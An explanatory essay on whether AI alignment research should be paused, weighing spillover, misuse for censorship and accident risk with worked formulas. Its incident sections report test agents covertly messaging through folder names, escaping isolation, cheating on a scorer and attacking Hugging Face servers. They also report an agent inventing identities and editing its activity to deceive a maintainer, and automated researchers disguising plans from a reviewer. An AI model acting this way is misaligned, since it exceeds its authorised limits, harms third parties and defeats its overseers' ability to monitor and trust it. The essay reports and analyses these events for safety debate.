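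Critics of mistaken refusals may still want models to refuse some requests. *When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary on the same incident, accepts that a model should refuse to give detailed directions for self-harm or to help with clearly criminal acts.

The argument from freedom therefore supports halting some projects, such as training chatbots to refuse requests for lawful information or blocking every jailbreak, but not research on systems that act against the people operating them. Someone who objects to Microsoft Word checking documents would object far more if it rewrote them overnight and hid the changes.

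### Making AI useful enough to sell

Other critics worry about capability spillover. Alignment makes AI systems more useful, so companies deploy them sooner and have more money to build the next ones.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, gives the example of a robot that cleans a house as well as a human cleaner. Besides seeing and moving, the robot has to know that crumpled paper on the floor is rubbish but crumpled paper on the desk is somebody's homework. Nobody can write all such distinctions down as a formula. Teaching the robot what people want is an alignment problem, and the developer has no product worth selling until somebody solves it.

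Garfinkel finds this encouraging because the developer has a strong financial reason to solve the problem and can't put the robot in anyone's home until it does. A pessimist would answer that once the robot goes on sale, the profits pay for more capable robots, and the techniques that worked on a cleaning robot may not work on them.

Readers of *The case for stopping AI safety research* disagreed in the comments about whether safety research spills over into AI progress. One argued that fears of spillover are unfounded because progress comes from making models bigger, which safety research doesn't do. Another replied that making models usable allows companies to keep making them bigger. The reply is persuasive, since bigger models are expensive and paying customers help cover the cost.

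ChatGPT is the best-known case. Wang and Göksel note that OpenAI had released the underlying language model months before ChatGPT became a sensation, and they attribute the change to post-training and a simple chat interface. But the public got both at once, so we can't tell how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF and how much to the interface.

RLHF can also improve the model itself. *Could AI alignment research be bad?* says that RLHF can increase an AI's learning efficiency, and the Anthropic team found in 2022 that it improved their larger models' scores on some standard tests.

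Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in 2023 that it had sped up AI only slightly, because developers had other ways to make models usable. He also argued that holding it back would have made later progress more abrupt. His critics thought he was underrating the investment that ChatGPT attracted.

Their disagreement depends on how soon companies would have found RLHF or a substitute on their own. A usable chatbot was worth so much money that companies probably would have found one soon, though no one can test this. If that is right, halting similar research today would achieve little, because companies now have even more reason to do it themselves.

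More recent cases support both sides of the argument. According to CNA, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has protections meant to block cyber work. Such controls presumably make it easier for a company to sell a model while withholding its hacking skills. In China, a chatbot must pass tests of its behaviour before release, so developers need alignment to reach the market.

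But refusals also lose customers. Hugging Face took its logs to a Chinese model, and the Pentagon excluded Claude over restrictions that Anthropic wouldn't drop. Refusal training can therefore slow deployment, while training a model to do what its customers want speeds it up. So the spillover objection applies less to the refusal training that libertarians most dislike than to training for helpfulness.

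Another commenter tried to put an upper limit on how much safety research speeds up capabilities, estimating that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If both groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full-time would speed up progress by less than 10%, and accidental spillover should have a smaller effect. The commenter compared this with a scenario in which safety researchers stop publishing and their work slows by half.

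This is a good argument against a complete halt, but it is about averages. A small team can still find the one missing technique that a product needs to reach the market, and RLHF may have been such a technique.

A better test of a project is whether it brings working alignment closer by more than it brings dangerous AI closer. Even this test can mislead because, as *Could AI alignment research be bad?* points out, a project may speed up a part of alignment that wasn't causing the delay. Suppose that safe AI requires two pieces of research, one taking ten years and the other four, and that separate teams can work on them at the same time. A new technique cuts the four years to one but also brings dangerous AI forward by a year. The technique saves more years of research than the one it takes away, but the longer piece still takes ten years, and researchers now have a year less to finish it.

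The people most worried about spillover mostly want to halt research on current models. *The case for stopping AI safety research* argues that safety researchers are solving easy problems, that capabilities developers get the results without doing the work, and that fixing today's failures will leave only failures nobody can understand. Readers pointed out that this applies to work such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and jailbreak protection, but not to everything called safety research. The author replied that a one-minute post couldn't cover the nuances and was meant to start a discussion.

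One reader objected that people usually solve hard problems by solving easier ones first, and that nobody could have landed a rocket on a barge before engineers had worked with simple automatic controllers. Another said he knew of almost nobody with a specific account of how tuning today's chatbots leads to safe systems much more capable than people. He wanted researchers to have more of a plan, but didn't want to shut the research down. Other suggestions were to concentrate on problems that appear only in more powerful systems, where there is less money to be made soon, and to keep results secret.

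Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, claims that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who gets it and how they use it. An obedient model will also obey someone building an unsafe one. Tools for understanding a model help its developers improve it, and a truthful model gives true answers to reckless engineers as well as careful ones.

Critch thinks that alignment advances almost always bring advanced AI closer, because companies immediately use whatever makes a model do what people want. But he doesn't think this is always bad. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to grips with what was happening. He also thinks a long delay might let computing power accumulate until a new system could suddenly use all of it. He asks researchers to think harder about how others will apply their work, but he doesn't ask them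 to stop.

Yum's argument also depends on who uses the technology, but it comes closer to supporting a complete halt because it applies to every successful alignment method. Kirk-Giannini describes and replies to this argument in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. He and Simon Goldstein had argued that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, would be easier to align than other advanced AI. Yum agrees but sees this as a problem, because an AI system that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to control. Yum lists good outcomes, such as better cancer detection, and bad ones, such as cyberattacks and surveillance, and concludes that the bad outweigh the good.

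Kirk-Giannini is defending his own proposal, but his objections are sound. Better surveillance and better cancer detection depend mostly on advances that will happen with or without alignment, so they shouldn't count on either side. What matters is the difference that alignment makes:

$$\text{net benefit}=\text{harm from misalignment prevented}-\text{harm from misuse added}$$

Yum's list leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, the harm that alignment is supposed to prevent. He thinks misalignment is often harmless and gives examples such as translation software that garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a catastrophe have in mind advanced systems that competently pursue unintended goals. If misalignment never got worse than a garbled name, Yum's pessimism would be reasonable. Otherwise, he needs to show that alignment adds more harm through misuse than it prevents,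 and Kirk-Giannini says he doesn't.

### Making AI look safe enough to build

A company probably wouldn't release a completely unreliable AI system, but *Could AI alignment research be bad?* warns that a partly aligned one might behave well enough in testing to win approval, and then fail in situations unlike its training. It also describes a "near miss", in which a system learns something close to human values but lacks one critical element and causes extreme suffering. The GPT-2 bug that reversed a reward was a small, harmless example of this. The page lists both as ways alignment research could go wrong and recommends caution, but doesn't call for a halt.

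Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turn this worry into a formal argument in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall while she would only break a few bones.

They then replace the climber with AI, which gives them four premises:

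1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we expect AI to have reached by then.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. A "failure" here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

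An invented example shows how the argument works and where it breaks. Suppose that an AI system has a 50% chance of failing each year, and that a safety measure would cut this to 25%. A failure in the first year does one unit of harm, and the harm grows by 25% for every year that passes. Only the first failure counts. If p is the yearly chance of failure and developers stop after N years, the expected harm is

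$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} p\,(1-p)^{t-1}\,(1.25)^{t-1}$$

| Developers stop | Expected harm without the measure | Expected harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| after 3 years | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| after 5 years | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| after 6 years | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| after 10 years | 1.32 | 1.90 |
| never | 1.33 | 4.00 |

If development never stops, the safety measure triples the expected harm, which is consistent with the climber argument. If development stops within five years, the measure does good, because there may be no failure before then. The argument therefore depends on its first premise, which could be false if development stops early enough. In the LessWrong discussion *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, one reader who had proposed alignment methods conceded that they were vulnerable to the argument.

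Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic view that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. This is partly because every safety measure depends on fallible people to write the rules and the code, and partly because destruction doesn't require the precision that safety does.

One could also deny that the first failure is what matters. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but we should obviously save it anyway. They reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. Losing the village might also frighten the town into protecting itself, though relying on that is grim because it means tolerating a disaster in the hope that people will learn from it.

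Their best concession is that some safety measures may allow AI to become more powerful while also reducing the damage when it fails. They compare these to handles fixed to the cliff, which would help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab on the way down. They mention containment and safe interruption as attempts to limit harm, though they doubt such measures could reliably prevent the worst outcomes. On that reading, the research to halt would be the kind that works like chalk, making a system behave well enough for its developers to keep going without making its eventual failure any less severe.

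Cappelen and colleagues published the argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They present it as a surprisingly hard puzzle to solve and don't call for a complete halt. They say the consequences of accepting it could include a ban on certain kinds of AI research, restrictions on hardware, or moving effort away from certain kinds of safety work.

They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which will bring a disaster sooner. There is little direct evidence for this kind of false reassurance, because outsiders rarely learn which systems a company would have abandoned if its safety team had been less successful.

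A commenter on *The case for stopping AI safety research* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early funder of the field, stopped funding the research and turned to advocacy. By this account, MIRI thought the research it had funded couldn't produce results quickly enough, which is a different reason from thinking it harmful.

*Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies don't need to build more powerful AI to learn how to align it, because existing systems already offer enough to occupy researchers for decades. It proposes halting the development of more powerful systems while researchers continue to study the current ones.

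## Why does deliberate misuse not by itself make alignment less valuable?

Ball and Hackemann devote most of their paper to the misuse of alignment methods and a single paragraph to why the research should continue anyway. They argue that misuse is real but doesn't make alignment less important, because poorly aligned systems also do harm. They cite reported cases in which a chatbot's missing or faulty alignment drove people to suicide. They expect criminals and terrorists to get much more out of a model without safeguards. They also argue that the stakes rise as AI systems act with more autonomy and less supervision, because a mistake can then do damage before anyone checks it.

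The point about autonomy supports further research better than the other two do. If research halted, a company could still use existing methods to train its chatbot to respond carefully to a suicidal user and to refuse requests for explosives. The other two points are therefore mostly reasons to use the methods we have. But those methods may not be good enough for systems that act for days without supervision.

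Even so, the argument leaves out the marginal effect of the research. Just as a town can depend on its fire brigade without needing a second one, alignment can matter enormously even if the next piece of alignment research would not do more good than harm.

### What the research changes

Kirk-Giannini's comparison of harm prevented with harm added can be broken down into probabilities and losses:

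$$\text{net value}=(\text{fall in accident probability}\times\text{accident loss})-(\text{rise in misuse probability}\times\text{misuse loss})$$

Here, an accident means serious harm from misalignment. In an invented example, an accident would cause 100 units of harm and misuse would cause 40. Alignment research cuts the probability of an accident from 10% to 7% but raises the probability of misuse from 50% to 52%.

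| | Loss | Probability without the research | Probability with it | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 100 | 10% | 7% | 10 | 7 |
| Misuse | 40 | 50% | 52% | 20 | 20.8 |
| Total | | | | 30 | 27.8 |

The research prevents 3 units of accident loss and adds 0.8 units of misuse loss, a net gain of 2.2 units. Misuse accounts for three-quarters of the remaining harm, but 20 of the 20.8 units of misuse loss would have occurred without the research.

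So misuse doesn't by itself make alignment less valuable. The starting level of 50% doesn't appear in the formula, so the research would still be worth 2.2 units if that level were 10% or 90%, provided the research added the same two points.

The research does more harm than good once it raises the risk of misuse by more than 7.5 percentage points, because the added expected loss (7.5% of 40, or 3) then outweighs the benefit from fewer accidents. With these losses, a project is worth doing if it adds fewer than 2.5 points of misuse risk for every point of accident risk it removes. People who weigh the losses differently will get different answers. Someone who expects misuse to end in a lasting dictatorship might think it as bad as an accident, or several times worse.

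| Misuse loss | Net value if misuse rises by two points | Rise in misuse that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +2.2 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | +1.0 | 3 points |
| 400 | −5.0 | 0.75 points |

The formula also relies on each loss staying the same size, which is a poor assumption for misuse. A better method of control could make existing government censorship of chatbots more effective, even if it led no new governments to censor theirs. In the example, the whole gain disappears if the misuse loss grows from 40 to a little over 44. The formula also leaves out capability spillover, which would be a further loss.

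### The attack on Hugging Face

Evidence that accidents happen has become much stronger since the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI tested an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. The company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its customers get. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

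OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how this isolation failed. The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another there, encoded in folder names, and one agent left a request for help that others found. They also discovered that flaws in the service let them reach the internet.

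METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. Within four hours, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and they thought the automatic scorer might reject flags obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and the most common reason they gave was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

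The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Nobody at OpenAI had ordered any of this, so it was misalignment rather than misuse. The company blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and readily adopting other agents' goals. One agent paused because the action looked unauthorised, then went ahead when another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents withdrew, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed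 as much as security had.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The damage in the OpenAI case was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. These incidents show that accidents of this size happen, but they are weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

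The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later in July. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

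In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

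These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because until then it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so bad instructions are only part of the explanation. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional.

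### Does more research make accidents less likely?

There are clearly accidents to prevent, but the formula depends on whether *further research* would prevent them. OpenAI's findings suggest that existing tools would have helped a great deal. In a test OpenAI built after the attack, running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also has a system that monitors what agents write while they reason, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Both claims are OpenAI's own, and the independent investigation didn't cover safeguards.

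But these tools leave the underlying tendency in the model, and they help only when someone remembers to switch them on. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by looking for hidden files or probing the network became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that the training then reinforced them. It is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This new alignment work is aimed at a cause of the attack, but OpenAI's August account gives no results for it.

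The best recent evidence that research can reduce known failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. The agents worked on one of ten failures at a time, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results, so they could build on one another's methods. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, had its code approved by an automated reviewer, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score.

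The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

A model that resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to full resistance. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. A method that did nothing on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

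The best method for each of the ten failures also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. It beat the best idea from a group of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the group worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The methods also reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

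A later experiment came closer to a commercial system. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

These results concern failures that someone has already described and can measure. One of the ten was reward hacking, the kind of cheating behind the Hugging Face attack, but the model in that test had only 2 billion weights. The audits also lasted no more than five turns of conversation, whereas the OpenAI agents misbehaved over several days and encouraged one another. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only during long tasks, which are slow and expensive to study.

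The team also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in some they disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these attempts became a reported result.

Errors that nobody catches are more worrying. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could look convincing and still contain systematic mistakes, because much of alignment depends on judgements that are hard to check. Developers would then believe that a new system was safe when it wasn't. In the formula, the expected fall in accidents would not happen, and accidents could even rise if false confidence led a company to take more risks.

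Experts disagree about how much further alignment research can reduce risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from March 2026, reports that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. By his estimate, further research could lower that risk by at most eight percentage points. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If he is right, such work prevents almost no harm, and even a small increase in misuse would outweigh its benefit.

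Others expected research to matter more. Greenblatt thought a serious effort, with international coordination, could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet superhuman. Everyone quoted spoke before the Hugging Face attack. The attack gives some support to Leike's view that the work isn't finished.

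### Censors have other options

The misuse side of the formula depends on what a censor could do without the research. Ball and Hackemann list bans as an alternative to alignment techniques. Western chatbots aren't available in China, and in 2023 the Chinese authorities also blocked Hugging Face. Censors can also use keyword lists and output filters, which need no alignment research. Long before chatbots existed, foreign companies were censoring their own products to get into the Chinese market, as Google did with its search results.

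A censor who wants a compliant chatbot can already have one. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models refused most requests about lawful political activity in China. Once a provider can pass the national standard's refusal tests with existing methods, a better method does little more to satisfy the regulator.

These substitutes have drawbacks, though. A ban deprives the country's own businesses of a useful product, and a keyword filter blocks tourists along with dissidents. Alignment allows a government to have a capable chatbot that avoids the forbidden subjects, so the government gives up less by censoring. New research therefore helps the censor only to the extent that it improves on the best existing substitute. That improvement may be small, but it probably isn't zero.

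### What could make the added misuse large

The automated researchers could make control much cheaper. One agent costs about \$4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers \$150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost \$960 in model fees, plus the cost of the processors and an initial literature survey. The code is public, and the winning dataset for the early version of Opus 4.8 had only about 2,400 examples, taken from simple templates and public datasets. Published training recipes for open models have used hundreds of thousands of examples.

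The agents improve whatever the tests measure. A provider could presumably replace the tests for deception with two banks of questions, one that the model must refuse and one that it must answer. The Chinese standard already requires both. The provider would need several different tests, because in the study improvements aimed at a single test didn't generalise. It would also need an agent that wouldn't refuse the work.

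New research could also make censorship more robust. Liu and colleagues' automated search got past most of the Chinese models' refusals. The study's jailbreak tests include rewording, role play and strings of text designed to confuse the model, and a method that resists all three would help a censor's chatbot as much as anyone else's. Subtler methods are probably the worst prospect, because a mild slant is so hard for outsiders to detect that the added harm could be large without anyone knowing.

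If cheaper control also lowers the cost of making a separate version for each country, companies have less reason to apply the strictest country's rules to everyone. Users in other countries are then more likely to keep an uncensored version, although users in the censoring country face more effective censorship.

### Alignment also prevents misuse

Alignment research can reduce misuse as well as add to it. Much of the work is meant to stop criminals and other attackers outside the company, and when it succeeds, they misuse models less. One of the ten failures in the automated study was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI agent obeys them. Training an agent to ignore such instructions protects its user but helps a censor very little, because a censor who controls the model doesn't need to hide instructions from it.

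The misuse term therefore combines two changes that can have opposite signs. Suppose the research in the earlier example also lowers the probability of criminal misuse by two percentage points, and that such misuse would also cause a loss of 40. The expected loss from crime then falls by 0.8 units, which offsets the increase from censorship and returns the net value to 3. A larger drop would make the research reduce expected losses from misuse overall.

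Adding up the benefits and harms may obscure an unfair exchange, since the people protected from fraud and the people denied information can live in different countries. Making a bank in Ohio safer does little for a user in Guangzhou who is denied information.

### Alignment and its applications

Some defenders of alignment research would object to counting censorship against it. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) defines alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. Christiano leaves the separate question of what designers should want to developers, customers and lawmakers. He worked on the technical problem mainly because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at 10–20%.

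Shortly after ChatGPT's release, he worried that companies would use alignment to make their chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. Frustrated users might then turn against alignment itself, including the part meant to prevent a catastrophe. One reader replied that this was already happening. Stability AI had filtered sexual content out of the training data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0. The new version apparently drew people less well because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of them. The reader knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine to train an alternative.

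The distinction helps us decide whom to blame. If a company trains its chatbot to conceal a massacre, the people who ordered the training are responsible for it, not a researcher who studied how to make models honest. Christiano concluded that people who dislike such uses should oppose those uses, or AI development as a whole, rather than the work that makes AI less dangerous.

But the two share methods, as Christiano acknowledges when he says that researchers can develop alignment techniques on existing systems. They also share institutions. Chen and Kirchner both list Anthropic as an affiliation, and their last experiment used the company's model. Anthropic also decides which requests its commercial models refuse, so the researchers can't control how the company applies the methods they give it. The formula includes the consequences of the research regardless of who is to blame for them,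 so the misuse term remains unchanged.

In the comments on *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, one reader suggested that alignment might concentrate power in the hands of developers or governments, and that researchers could instead work on AI that serves the values of humanity as a whole. The reader added that some people might think concentrated power worse than extinction. Christiano doubted that any technique could serve humanity's values without also being able to serve those of a smaller group. He had little sympathy for the view that concentrated power is worse than extinction, and thought that anyone who held it should argue for it openly. Holding that view means giving misuse a larger loss than accidents in the formula, and with a misuse loss of 400, the invented project is a mistake.

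Another reader wrote that AI developers didn't share his values, so an AI system aligned with them certainly wouldn't do what he wanted, whereas a misaligned one might. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence against this, because when the agents stopped doing what OpenAI wanted, they pursued a better test score, which was no use to users either.

Christiano also thought that developers already had "crappier ways" to change how AI behaves, so a lack of alignment wouldn't leave a model neutral. This is a better defence than the distinction itself, because it gives a reason to think alignment adds little to the harm from misuse instead of ignoring that harm.

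### When misuse lowers the value of a project

Misuse makes a project less valuable only if the project lets someone do harm they couldn't already do. Alignment projects vary a lot in how much new ability to do harm they provide.

| Project | Harm it could prevent | What it adds for a censor |
|---|---|---|
| Training agents to stop when a task is broken | attacks like the one in July | almost nothing |
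| Resisting prompt injection | attackers taking over a user's agent | very little |
| Resisting jailbreaks | criminals getting dangerous help | refusals that users can't get round |
| Holding a position when the user disagrees | chatbots that encourage delusions | a model that defends false claims |

The last two projects may still be worth doing, because a project can lose some of its value without becoming harmful on balance. Jailbreak resistance adds little to misuse while existing methods give a censor enough compliance, but it adds more once users have learned to get past those methods. Jailbreak resistance is also worth less in a model that can't do much damage, since a criminal could extract little from it.

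A project is harder to justify if the accident it addresses is mild, or if existing safeguards would prevent it once a company switched them on, because even a modest increase in misuse can then outweigh the benefit. Given the losses in the invented example, a project that reduces accidents by one point and increases misuse by three has a net value of −0.2.

It also matters how much harm the misuse could do and whether that harm would be permanent. Users may eventually notice that a chatbot avoids an embarrassing subject, and they can switch to another. A method for giving a model a hidden loyalty would be far more dangerous, since the people it was loyal to might seize power before anyone found out. Even a tiny increase in the chance of that could justify dropping a project, unless the same work made hidden loyalties easier to detect.

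## Would a pause work, and what would be paused?

A research team can drop one dangerous project on its own, but a pause requires other people to comply. How many people depends on what the pause covers, and "pause AI research" can mean at least four things.

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt alignment research | universities, non-profit groups and company safety teams everywhere | training of stronger models; censorship with published methods |
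| Halt particular risky safety experiments | the companies and evaluators that run them | other alignment research; most training |
| Withhold publication | researchers and their employers | the research itself, and its use by whoever did it |
| Pause the training of stronger models | every company and government able to train one | research on existing models; censorship with existing models |

Many advocates of a pause on AI training want to give alignment research time to catch up. They therefore disagree with people who want to halt alignment research, though the two groups can sound like allies.

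A pause could also apply to the release of finished models. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the model responsible.

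### If only the alignment researchers stop

If alignment research paused, capability work would continue. Suppose safety research supplies a tenth of all progress towards very powerful AI, which is about the upper limit one commenter estimated, and such AI is ten years away. Without that contribution, the same progress would take about eleven years. The pause would delay very powerful AI by about a year, but there would be no new work on keeping the systems under control during all eleven years.

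The people most likely to comply with a pause are those who worry about AI, while those who don't would carry on. Companies would also continue the alignment work their customers pay for, such as making chatbots follow instructions. The work most likely to stop is research that no customer pays for, such as studying how a future system might deceive its developers. A pause meant to prevent censorship would therefore stop that research while leaving in place the work that could be used to censor.

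Censors would keep the published methods, which already let them build compliant chatbots. A pause would deny them only later improvements, a small benefit compared with the loss of all other alignment research.

Withholding publication can't take back methods that are already public either. It leaves a new method with the company that discovered it, which may be the one to misuse it. It also stops other developers from copying good ideas. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for example, Amodei (2026) justifies Anthropic's existence partly by the hope that rivals will adopt the safety techniques it publishes.

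Halting particular experiments is much easier to arrange. Few organisations can run hundreds of agents in a hacking test, and after the summer's incidents they have good reason to stop running such tests where the agents could reach the internet. But developers also use hacking tests to find out what a model can do before anyone else does, so a company that cancels them may release a dangerous model without knowing it.

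### Product development or safety research?

Any pause needs a rule about which work must stop. Preference training makes that rule hard to write, because the same comparisons between answers can teach a model both to be useful and to refuse harmful requests. If a ban on alignment research exempted product development, a company could continue most of its current work and call it product development. Similarly, if a ban on capability work exempted safety research, a company could call its capability work safety research.

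Anthropic already has a rule with such an exemption. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, but alignment, security and safety work can continue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which research falls into each category. For example, its engineers might use the new model to find out why an older one cheats on long tasks. A fix would make the next model both safer and better at finishing the job, so Anthropic could honestly classify the work as either safety or capabilities research.

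The staff are hard to separate too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. These employees could presumably move back.

A size limit would avoid arguments about purpose. Developers would pause training runs above a certain amount of computing power and continue with smaller ones. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 when it put its largest planned run on hold but carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved and to gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A complete ban on training would have stopped the smaller runs too. But a size limit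 would also stop any alignment research that needs the largest models, and researchers disagree about how much research that is.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed paused until 28 August, according to the company's later account, *Path to Astra*. OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

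OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. It also paused work in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and much of the Astra work had to wait for better-protected systems. Help Net Security reports that safety and alignment work had priority in the move to those systems. Some alignment research had therefore presumably stopped too, though the pause was not aimed at it.

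Anthropic's summer measures came closer to deliberately halting safety research. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise, for several weeks. The evaluations are safety research because they measure how dangerous a model is. Anthropic stopped them because of how they had gone wrong, not to censor research.

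Calls for a general slowdown came next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His essay links its slogan to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

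Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time over alignment and safeguards, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability and more thorough testing among his proposed uses for the extra time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call but insisted that pacing isn't stopping. He said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to proceed, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

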